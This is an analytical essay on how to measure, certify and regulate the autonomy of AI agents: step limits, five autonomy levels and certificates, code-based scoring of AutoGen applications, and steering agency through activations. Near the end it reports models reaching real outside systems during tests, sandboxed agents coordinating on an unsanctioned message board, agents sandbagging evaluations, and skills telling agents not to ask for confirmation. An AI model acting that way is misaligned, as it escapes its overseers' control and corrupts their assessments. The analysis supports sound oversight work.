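Osogami's proposal appears to have drawn no direct published reply, but Kaptein and colleagues also want to regulate sequences of actions, judging each proposed action in light of the agent's earlier ones. Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be fine, but sending an email after reading the database could leak private data. That sequence has only two actions, so almost any autonomy limit would allow it. Their method estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation.

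The drawback is that someone has to specify the forbidden combinations in advance, while Osogami assumes that nobody can list every route to a global catastrophe. A regulator could sensibly use both approaches, with content rules for known dangers and a length limit for unforeseen ones. Neither proposal has experimental results to support it.

Both also depend on what people do when an agent stops. Osogami would let an agent that reaches its limit consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, which suggest that such supervision is often poor. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, and human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 89 per cent for an automated check. Those reviewers saw commands before they ran, whereas someone who reviews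 ten completed actions has more context but may be too late to prevent harm.

Many companies already use short limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of agents in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems whose developers reported how many steps the system ran before a person intervened, 68 per cent ran for at most ten and 47 per cent for fewer than five. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, but interviews showed that teams chose such limits deliberately, mainly for reliability. A legal limit of ten steps would therefore have required little change from many of these teams in 2025.

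Stopping a model every ten actions would probably waste more of its ability now, because models' time horizons (the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person) have grown. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default in Claude Code, according to Unless.

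## Five levels of autonomy and certificates for agents

An autonomy limit determines how often a person has to step in, but not what they can do when they step in. Feng and colleagues define five rising levels of autonomy by the role the developer leaves to the user, from operator at Level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at Level 5. Companies have started to use these levels. Feng and colleagues also propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and they sketch a test for finding an agent's level, but the test measures something other than that level.

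### One research request at each level

Feng and colleagues describe a single agent throughout, one that can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer it shares with its user. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At Level 1, the user does the research and the agent assists. It suggests search queries, summarises reports when asked and offers completions when the user writes code to chart a dataset. The user controls the whole plan, and the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.

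A Level 2 agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before dividing up the work. In the example, the user keeps the data analysis and gives the agent the reading. When the agent reports that an article is behind a paywall, the user tells it to skip the article. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over its work at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

At Level 3, the user may lose that power to take over. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may not be able to edit the document directly.

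At Level 4 the agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It chooses its own datasets and stops only if it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval. The user can list these actions before the work starts. A Level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants for the report, whereas the Level 4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm.

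At Level 5, the user gets a finished report. They can read the activity log while the agent works but cannot answer questions or correct mistakes, and their only control is an emergency switch that stops the agent. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as sealed test environments and material so complex that a person's input would make the result worse.

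### How far autonomy is a design decision

The model, tools and computer are the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a decision for the developer, separate from capability.

This is most convincing when a developer wants less autonomy, since orchestration code can stop any agent before each action. The middle levels need more than orchestration code. A Level 3 agent has to detect when the user's expertise would help, and a Level 4 agent has to identify consequential actions that the user did not list in advance. Feng and colleagues treat both as open questions. An agent that is bad at this will sometimes behave like a Level 5 agent, whatever its developer intended, because it will miss cases where it should consult the user.

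Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of pause. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step every time, while an escalation happens when the agent judges that it should not continue alone. A developer can build in a checkpoint, but an escalation is only as reliable as the model's judgement. A regulator in a critical sector would be wise to count only checkpoints when assigning a level.

On a rival scale by Mirsky, an agent reaches Level 3 out of 5 only if it can recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand it to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, and they appeared to reach only Level 2. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that did all this without asking would be near the top. A legal ceiling at Mirsky's Level 2 would have the odd effect of admitting agents that can't recognise their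 limits and excluding those that can.

### The autonomy certificate

Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, certification would work as follows:

1. The developer picks a level and writes an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher.
2. The developer submits the case to a third party, along with a working agent set up privately for testing. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.
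3. The third party runs its own private evaluations to check the agent against the case.
4. If the agent passes, the third party issues a certificate with a maximum level. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
5. Other developers, and other agents, can read the certificate in the agent's metadata.
6. If the developer changes the model, prompts or tools, or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate needs renewal. Minor changes may go through faster.

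The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which California already requires from makers of driverless cars. An autonomy case is not an argument that the agent is safe, but a developer could use it as part of one. For example, a hospital's supplier might argue that a Level 3 agent is acceptable because it will consult a doctor before acting.

Certificates would also help assessors decide what to concentrate on, which would be long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5 and how the agent decides to ask for feedback at Levels 2 and 3. Developers could use them to avoid combining agents poorly. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for orders, while a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit it easily.

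Feng and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for asking only whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn its own revenue and a Level 4 agent can do so after one simple approval. The risks are similar, but the Level 5 agent looks more dangerous on such a test. The criticism is right, but using their levels as a legal limit creates the same problem. A ban on Level 5 would allow a Level 4 agent that is almost as risky, especially if approval has become a formality.

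The renewal rule settles when an altered agent counts as a different one, a question Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can change a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. The rule could be expensive, since a company that adjusts its prompts every week would need a renewal every week unless the third party exempted small changes. An agent that browses the web also works in an environment that changes even when its developer does nothing.

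According to Feng and colleagues, the closest existing analogy is the certificates that the internet company Cloudflare offers to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. But a computer can check a website's configuration in seconds. Certifying an agent as "no higher than Level 3" makes a claim about everything it will do, and a third party can test only a sample of that, as with Osogami's action sequences.

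### The assisted evaluation

Neither capability benchmarks nor inspection of an agent's code would be enough to establish its level, in Feng and colleagues' view, because neither captures how the agent and user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. The assessor chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, T, and then proceeds as follows:

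1. Run the agent on the tasks with no help. If its success rate is at least T, it is a Level 5 agent.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a user who gives the help typical of Level 4, such as approvals and rejections. Keep a log of the help.
3. If it still falls short, add the help typical of Level 3, then Level 2, then Level 1.
4. Stop at the first round in which the agent reaches T, and use the log to assign the level that matches the help given.

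An agent's grade is roughly the highest level L for which s(L) ≥ T, where s(L) is its success rate with the help typical of level L and T is the threshold success rate. Grading a Level 1 agent takes five rounds, so an assessor can save time by starting at the expected level and moving up or down.

The results for one invented agent show how much depends on T:

| Help from the user | Success rate |
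|---|---|
| None (Level 5) | 62% |
| Approvals and rejections (Level 4) | 68% |
| Feedback and preferences (Level 3) | 83% |
| Shared work (Level 2) | 91% |
| Direction of every step (Level 1) | 96% |

The agent is Level 5 with T at 60 per cent, Level 3 at 80 per cent and Level 2 at 90 per cent. Harder tasks would also lower its grade. Neither change affects the agent or the user's role in real use, so if autonomy is a design decision, the grade should stay the same.

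### Why a weak agent gets a low grade

Suppose a company uses a weak agent to pay invoices, with no approval steps and nobody watching. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, so this is a Level 5 agent. The assisted evaluation, however, puts it at Level 2, because it handles only 40 per cent of the test invoices correctly on its own and reaches a threshold of 80 per cent only when a user shares the work.

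The evaluation measures how much help the agent needs to do the job well, whereas the definition concerns how much involvement the developer has designed in, which in this case is none. Feng and colleagues say that a "not-so-capable agent" can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, yet their test would give such an agent a lower rating once the tasks became difficult for it. No published response to their work appears to make this objection.

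The mistake is dangerous for a regulator. A rule that kept agents above Level 3 out of finance would admit the invoice agent because it makes so many errors. If the developer replaced the model with a better one, the agent would pass the test on its own, rise to Level 5 and lose its access. An agent that deliberately did badly in the test would also receive a lower level.

Strong agents can get the wrong grade too. An agent might be excellent at its job but have orchestration code that requires approval before every action. If the assessor removes the approval steps for the first round, the agent passes alone and is graded Level 5, although no customer runs it that way. If the steps stay in, it stalls in the first round and passes in the next, when a user is there to approve. That suggests Level 4, even though Feng and colleagues list approval before actions as a Level 1 control. A careful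 reader of the log might notice this, but the procedure has no rule for it. An agent that cannot accept help gets no grade if it fails alone, because the later rounds change nothing for it.

The trouble may arise because Feng and colleagues set out to measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but their procedure finds the minimum involvement needed for success. An agent that doesn't notice its mistakes needs help without requesting it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, combines the same two ideas when it describes autonomy as how little human input a system needs "either to oversee a task or make it work correctly".

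The assisted evaluation could still help set a limit. If the invoice agent reaches 80 per cent only when a person shares the work, nobody should run it with less human involvement, and a maximum of Level 2 would be sensible. But that result does not show that the agent stays at Level 2, which is what the autonomy case has to prove.

A better certification test would run the agent in the configuration customers will use and record where it stops. The assessor could include actions that need approval, refuse some of the agent's requests, ignore others and see whether it goes ahead anyway. The agent's accuracy would not affect the result. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly proposes that certification should examine whether an agent completes its task within authorised limits and leaves a record people can review. Each certificate would cover a particular task, so permission to compare products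 would not extend to paying for them, and the standard would be stricter for irreversible actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy.

### The OECD's four degrees

A simpler scale avoids the problem with weak agents. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes four degrees of "action autonomy" in its framework for classifying AI systems. The degrees come from a typology first developed for aviation and correspond well to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

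| Degree | What happens to the system's output | Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system cannot act on it; a person uses or ignores it | 2 to 4 |
| Low | The system acts on it if a person agrees | 5 |
| Medium | The system acts on it unless a person vetoes | 6 |
| High | The system acts on it with no human involvement | 7 to 10 |

An assessor can learn a lot about a system's degree of action autonomy by asking what the system does if the person does nothing. At the lower two degrees it takes no action, and at the upper two it goes ahead. The degree does not depend on competence, so the invoice agent has high action autonomy even if it performs badly. The OECD refers to a human where Feng and colleagues refer to a user, so supervision by another AI system would not lower the degree. The OECD considers high action autonomy a particular concern in critical functions.

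Like Sheridan and Verplank's levels, the four degrees apply to a single action, not to an agent as a whole. A regulator could therefore set a degree for each type of action. For example, an electricity company's agent might have high autonomy to read meters but low autonomy to open a circuit breaker.

Systems can be misgraded even on a scale with only four degrees. In a February 2022 presentation of the framework, the OECD gave the text generator GPT-3 a low degree of action autonomy because a person had to act to use its text. But under the framework's definition, a system that cannot act on its output has no action autonomy.

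The OECD returned to the subject in February 2026 with a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The paper repeats the four degrees and suggests further work on classifying agents by level of autonomy and other features, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

### Who uses the levels

Staufer and colleagues graded 30 products for the AI Agent Index, the widest application of the five levels so far. Chat assistants mostly fell between Levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Agents on business platforms often ran at Levels 3 to 5 once deployed, although the people who set them up had much closer control during setup. The grades came from public documents, without experimental testing, and Feng co-authored the Index, so it is weak evidence that independent assessors would agree on the grades.

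The Index shows that one product can cover several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4, so a Level 3 limit would not determine whether a bank could use it. The Index also found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, even though an emergency switch is the only control Feng and colleagues require at Level 5.

ExxonMobil has gone further by rating an agent's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate five-level scales, according to *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). An agent's capability sets the highest autonomy the company will consider. Staff then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

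They report two deployed systems, both running one level below their capability:

- One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of Level 4 but runs at Level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data in other systems.
- The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of Level 3 but runs at Level 2, where it only gives advice. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

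The agents in the sensor system are each at capability Level 3, but together they reach Level 4. Certifying them separately would therefore understate what they can do together.

This approach separates the two things that the assisted evaluation combines, but it handles very simple systems poorly. A controller that switches a pump on and off would have the lowest capability, which would limit it to the lowest level of autonomy, where a person triggers every task, yet such controllers have run unattended for decades. Zheng and colleagues also give no figures on whether the lower levels prevented any errors.

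*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels in a risk questionnaire from the Responsible AI Institute. Level 5 always puts an agent in the high-risk tier, while Levels 3 and 4 raise a borderline case from low to medium. The questionnaire would flag the unsupervised invoice agent, but only if the user answers honestly, because the user selects the level from a list and nobody measures it. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change, much as Feng and colleagues do for certificates.

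The certificates have had less success. *A2AS* (2025) describes "behavior certificates" that list an agent's permitted tools and actions, and software can enforce these limits while the agent runs. But developers issue these certificates, or companies sign their own, without an independent examiner, and the certificates don't state a level of autonomy.

No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted the five levels or issued an autonomy certificate by December 2026. The think tank interface has suggested classifying agents by autonomy as a first step towards liability rules. Four UK regulators come close to part of the idea in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which calls for clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval but stresses that it is not policy. Official work elsewhere has focused on identifying agents. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026),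 Singapore's framework of January 2026 requires each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of who authorised its actions. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards the following month, and an associated paper notes that organisations often run agents under generic service accounts instead of giving each agent its own identity.

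## Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

An inspector can find out when an agent stops for human input by reading its orchestration code, without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a scoring method and tries it on ten applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source agent framework. Inspectors can read the code before release, and doing so costs less than testing a running agent and can't cause an accident.

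The score does not depend on the agent's competence. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation would place the error-prone invoice agent at Level 2, but here it would get the highest grade for lack of human involvement because its code has no step for consulting a person.

### Five attributes, three grades

Cihon and colleagues want to measure "decision autonomy", a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. But two of the five attributes they score, actions and environment, concern how much the system could affect, which other authors would count as agency.

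| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that stops the agent from directly altering the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible order, with a set end | No set end |
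| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

For each attribute, the inspector looks for particular settings in the code. For orchestration, the setting is the maximum number of rounds or automatic replies. A maximum of one gets the lowest grade, anything above one gets the middle grade, and no maximum gets the highest. A maximum of two rounds therefore gets the same grade as a maximum of a million, although the two would be completely different under Osogami's autonomy limit. A developer could avoid the highest grade by setting a maximum that no run ever reaches.

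Cihon and colleagues leave out some properties that depend on the model or on how a company deploys the agent, such as how specific the agent's goals are and what happens when it fails. They also don't combine the five grades into one score, so a regulator who wanted a single threshold would have the difficult task of weighting the grades.

### How one setting decides a grade

AutoGen gives each agent a setting called `human_input_mode`, which has three possible values:

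- `ALWAYS`: the agent asks a person for input after every step. This gets the lowest autonomy grade.
- `TERMINATE`: the agent asks only when it reaches a condition for ending the conversation. This gets the middle grade, as does an application whose agents have different settings.
- `NEVER`: the agent asks nobody. This gets the highest grade.

Changing one word in a simple agent's code from `ALWAYS` to `NEVER` moves the agent from the lowest autonomy grade to the highest, even though its model, tools and task stay the same.

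If the developer leaves the setting out, the grade depends on the type of agent. AutoGen's tutorial gives `TERMINATE` as the default for its basic conversational agent. The reference pages for AG2, a project that continues AutoGen's code, give `ALWAYS` as the default for the agent that stands in for the user. Searching the code for the setting would find nothing in either case, so the inspector has to know which framework and version the agent uses.

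The word can also mislead. Cihon and colleagues note that an agent set to `ALWAYS` may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. This is close to the time-limited veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, yet the agent gets the same grade as one that waits indefinitely. Under `TERMINATE`, a person who replies instead of ending the conversation resets the count of automatic replies, so the agent can send the maximum number again. In an application with many agents, one may talk to the user while the others do the work with no human input.

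How often an agent needs approval is also hard to score. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They tentatively answer that it depends on which actions require approval, and a three-value setting doesn't record that.

### Ten applications

The pilot covered five of the most popular code repositories that depend on AutoGen, judged by GitHub stars, and five others that Cihon and colleagues considered significant. Three researchers scored all ten, and the published grades are their consensus.

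Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. Letta and Langflow received the highest autonomy grade on everything except observability. No application received the highest grade for observability because all ten kept at least some logs. The most restricted application was GraphRag_Ollama, which reasons over a user's data and received the lowest grade for environment, orchestration and human involvement.

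Two of the grades for human involvement are hard to explain. Cihon and colleagues describe GraphRag_Ollama and Dream Team, a set of agents for software development, in the same way. In each, one agent involves a person, while the agents that carry out the work run without human involvement. Under their rule, mixed settings like these get the middle grade, but they gave GraphRag_Ollama the lowest grade and Dream Team the highest. The code may explain the difference, but a company whose grade put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold would want to know the reason.

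Other grades cover a range of possible agents, because AutoGen Studio and Composio are platforms on which users build their own agents with more or less autonomy. Cihon and colleagues want later work to separate platforms from finished applications. The researchers also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. Regulators could probably influence many agents at once by setting standards for the defaults in popular frameworks.

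### How far the three researchers agreed

People who hand out grades at random will still agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa is a statistic that measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of grader pairs that agree, averaged over all applications. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the graders chose grades at random but used each grade as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the graders used three grades equally often, Pₑ would be one third, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean that pairs agreed 76 per cent of the time.

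Across all five attributes, the researchers' kappa was 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement by a common convention. The table gives the figures by attribute, with the number of applications at each consensus grade. The last column is an estimate of P that assumes the researchers' separate grades followed the same distribution as the consensus grades.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
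|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

Kappa for actions is less than half the figure for orchestration, even though the researchers probably agreed almost as often. Eight of the ten applications received the same grade, so grading at random in those proportions would produce agreement 68 per cent of the time, leaving little room for agreement above chance. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) warns that kappa and similar statistics are lower when one rating dominates. With only ten applications, changing a single grade can also shift kappa considerably.

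Even so, the result is a problem for a legal threshold based on actions. If a law kept agents with the highest action grade out of electricity substations, two inspectors would disagree about more than one agent in five, on the estimate above. Much of their agreement would come from obvious cases, but the law would matter most for agents near the threshold, where an inspector has to decide whether an agent can run any code or only a fixed set of tools. A company refused by one inspector would have good reason to request another.

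Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do. Requiring developers to declare every action, as Osogami proposes, would help, because inspectors could check a list instead of compiling one. For observability, the researchers found it hard to separate logs that help a developer from information that helps a user understand what the agent is doing. A regulator could leave out both attributes and use the ones that scorers agreed on more, but a rule based only on human involvement and orchestration would ignore how much damage an agent could do.

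### What the code does not show

Cihon and colleagues list four limits of their method. Code inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in complex surroundings and adjustments an agent makes in response to its user. It can miss an agent's dependence on outside data or a network connection. It also can't capture feedback, where an agent's actions change its environment, which in turn affects the agent.

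A more basic weakness of the environment grade is that the intended environment may differ from the actual one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it open. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents under test coordinated through an unsanctioned shared message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, there were about 1,200 of these agents, all in separate sandboxes. An inspector who relied on the intended design would have graded Anthropic's test environment as constrained and OpenAI's agents as isolated from one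 another. Checking the environment therefore requires testing its connections as well as reading its settings.

An approval step in an agent's code may cover one route to an action but not the others. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had overlapping routes to similar powers, such as a file tool and a command line that can both change files. Of these, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation control. Dai and colleagues also caution that finding a control in the code does not show that it works.

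Some supervision exists only as written instructions, which can change while the orchestration code stays the same. Many agents load "skills", shared files that explain how to do a particular kind of task. A skill for publishing software might tell the agent to proceed without confirmation, or to use a command option that suppresses the usual prompts. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million skills in English and estimate that about one in 17 contains an instruction that loosens human oversight. The estimate is approximate because it depends on an automatic classifier that was right about 80 per cent of the time. In the sample they labelled by hand, 70 per cent of such instructions applied unconditionally. An inspector would therefore need to read an agent's skills as well as its code.

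Code can also suggest more autonomy than an agent has in practice. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,487 code repositories for agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event. One project had logged 6,290 runs of such a workflow, but the agent did not start in any of the runs they checked. They note that a repository does not show whether a person is supervising an agent interactively, or whether anything enforces a spending limit written in a file. They found no declared level of autonomy in any repository they inspected.

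### Automating the inspection

Cihon and colleagues planned to extend their method to every open-source AutoGen application and have AI models do some of the grading. No published study appears to have done this by December 2026, but later work has automated parts of the job.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, built a program that reads an application's code and maps which agents can use which tools, which agents can pass work to others, and where approval is required. In their example, a research agent has no email tool but can pass its work to a second agent that does, and the map shows both this connection and the approval required before an email is sent. A search for a single setting could easily miss this indirect access to email. They ran the program on 5,399 applications built with five frameworks, not including AutoGen. The map shows everything the code permits and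 doesn't predict what the model will choose to do, which is an advantage for an action grade because a regulator wants to know the worst an agent could do.

Grading tools one at a time may also produce better agreement than grading a whole application. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used a language model to sort 177,436 agent tools into those that only read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Fourteen people checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. Agreement was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.3, on whether tools gave access to a restricted environment or an open one such as the web. Stein, who also worked on the AutoGen pilot, notes that tools do not determine autonomy, so a list of them could support the grade for actions but not the grade for human involvement.

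Searching for known phrases is less promising. Lulla and colleagues' searches found no files that set budgets for recurring agents. But when an AI model read the workflows, prompts and run records of 256 selected repositories, it recorded a limit on spending or turns in 101 of them.

AI graders' results depend on which files they are given. Naik and colleagues used language models to grade 30 agents on how well their developers had engineered them for safety and reliability, from zero to seven "stripes". These grades don't measure autonomy, but they were based on the same kind of code and documentation. The models could not determine a level for 12 agents because they lacked the necessary files. When the models graded identical evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. A regulator using such graders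 would have to specify which files they read, and even then Naik and colleagues cap agents at two stripes unless there is evidence from actual runs.

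## Measuring and adjusting agency inside the model

An inspector can learn from an agent's code what the model is allowed to do, but not whether it will do it. To find that out, Boddy and Joseph propose examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They also propose changing these numbers while the model runs to raise or lower its agency. They report no experiments, so any evidence on whether this would work has to come from research on similar techniques.

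Their motive is the fear of losing control of AI agents, which also led Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI". Boddy and Joseph hope to reduce the same risks while keeping some of the benefits of agents. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and define it by three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision from task to task, whatever the current task requires.
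- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first approach fails.

None of these dimensions covers how much the system can affect, so Feng and colleagues' calculator agent could score as high as an agent that controls a dam.

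### An earlier dashboard for chatbots

The proposal adapts a working prototype from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The prototype displays what a chatbot has inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change those inferences. It uses the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

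Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users of known types. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to tell the types apart. The best probes classified 94 to 98 per cent of the conversations held back for testing correctly.

To change what the chatbot had inferred, the researchers added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of the model's layers. A second set of probes, trained at the point where the model is about to answer, was slightly less accurate than the first but changed the answers more reliably. GPT-4 was given pairs of answers produced under opposite settings and had to match them to the right settings. Guessing would have been right half the time, and GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100 per cent of questions with the second set and 80 to 93 per cent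 with the first.

The changes also had side effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

### How an agency slider would work

Boddy and Joseph would replace the four user traits with their three dimensions of agency, each with its own slider:

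1. Someone sets a target between −1 and 1.
2. A reader probe computes the current level from the activations.
3. A control probe, trained on tasks with many steps, supplies a direction, v.
4. The system adds a multiple of v to the activations, h, so that h becomes h + αv. It does this in the layers where such changes affected behaviour most in separate tests.
5. A controller adjusts α until the reading reaches the target.

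The unit is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the reader's scores on a calibration suite, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Setting α to 1 raises the reader's raw score by one unit.

In Chen and colleagues' model, h has 5,120 numbers at each layer. For a simpler example, suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the reader computes the raw score for independent operation by doubling the first and adding the second, so the score is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Suppose also that scores on the calibration suite have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The model's score is then one standard deviation above average, so its reading is +1 if zero on the slider means average.

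The operator wants −0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of 2. The control direction is v = (0.5, 1). Adding it once raises the score by 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, or one standard deviation, as the calibration requires. The reading has to fall by 1.5 standard deviations, so α is −1.5:

h + αv = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (0.5, 1) = (1.25, −0.5)

The new score is 2 × 1.25 − 0.5 = 2, which meets the target. In a real model, later layers might cancel part of the change before it reaches the reader, and the controller would then have to measure again and correct α. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) and *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) both apply control engineering to activations, so this part of the design is plausible.

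The example also shows that the reading can reach the target even if the agent behaves exactly as before, because the controller changes the same numbers that the reader uses. Only a test of the agent's behaviour can show whether the slider changed it.

### Four uses in regulation

Boddy and Joseph suggest that AI systems in critical infrastructure have low preference rigidity, low independent operation, and high goal persistence to make them reliable. A research assistant could operate more independently, with low preference rigidity so that it still responds to its user.

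High persistence is a debatable choice for a control room because the definition does not distinguish a faulty sensor from a safety lock or an engineer who keeps refusing permission. The low independence setting would have to restrain the system, which works only if persistence and independence can be adjusted separately.

Boddy and Joseph describe four ways to use the measurements:

- **Mandatory testing.** Developers of high-risk agents would have to show before release that the agent stays controllable and within its agency level under adversarial conditions, much as carmakers crash-test cars.
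- **Limits by domain.** Each sector would have its own maximum, within a common scheme such as the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. A very capable model could still work in a sensitive sector at a low setting.
- **Insurance pricing.** Regulators would require disclosure and a minimum level of cover. Insurers would charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive sectors unless the developer added safeguards.
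- **Hard ceilings.** Above a maximum level, further development or deployment would have to stop. Boddy and Joseph compare this with emission standards and limits on nuclear material.

Mandatory testing is the most practical option, because an assessor can observe behaviour even if the sliders don't work. Insurance would take longer. Boddy and Joseph cite insurers' role in the spread of airbags, but those insurers could draw on crash records, and no equivalent records exist yet for AI agents.

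A hard ceiling on development conflicts with the idea of a slider. If agency is a setting, someone could later raise a model from −1 to +1. The ceiling would have to apply to the highest level anyone could make the model reach, which is much harder to measure than its current level.

### Evidence that steering works, and where it fails

The closest test of the idea is *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), by a single independent researcher. Yap tried to adjust five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, in the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked through 50 scenarios with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user for help.

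Steering had a strong effect on autonomy. Without it, the model asked the user 1.04 times per scenario on average and made 0.30 other tool calls. With the autonomy direction added at twice the basic strength, it asked 0.12 times and made 2.10 other calls. At five times the basic strength, it stopped calling tools altogether. But Yap reports only positive multipliers, and a regulator would mostly want to reduce autonomy.

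Adjusting other traits worked less well. No strength produced a significant increase in persistence, and at double strength the model gave up sooner. Turning up deference reduced how often the model consulted the user, from 1.04 times per scenario to 0.38. In Yap's training examples, deference meant following instructions literally and not challenging the user, which is evidently different from asking for help. A regulator who relied on a slider's name could easily misjudge its effect in the same way.

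Yap concludes that all five directions mainly affect a single tendency to act instead of asking the user. If that is right, the setting for critical infrastructure may be impossible to achieve, because raising persistence would also raise independence. But the evidence for Yap's conclusion is mixed. Yap counted a scenario as autonomous whenever the model did not ask the user, even if the model did nothing, and the persistence direction mostly suppressed activity.

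Even an accurate probe can also fail as a way to control the model. Yap's probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use probe gave a direction that led the model to act more. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) likewise found that a probe's direction suppressed tool use far less than one computed from average differences in activations. Boddy and Joseph's separate control probe is a sensible response to this problem.

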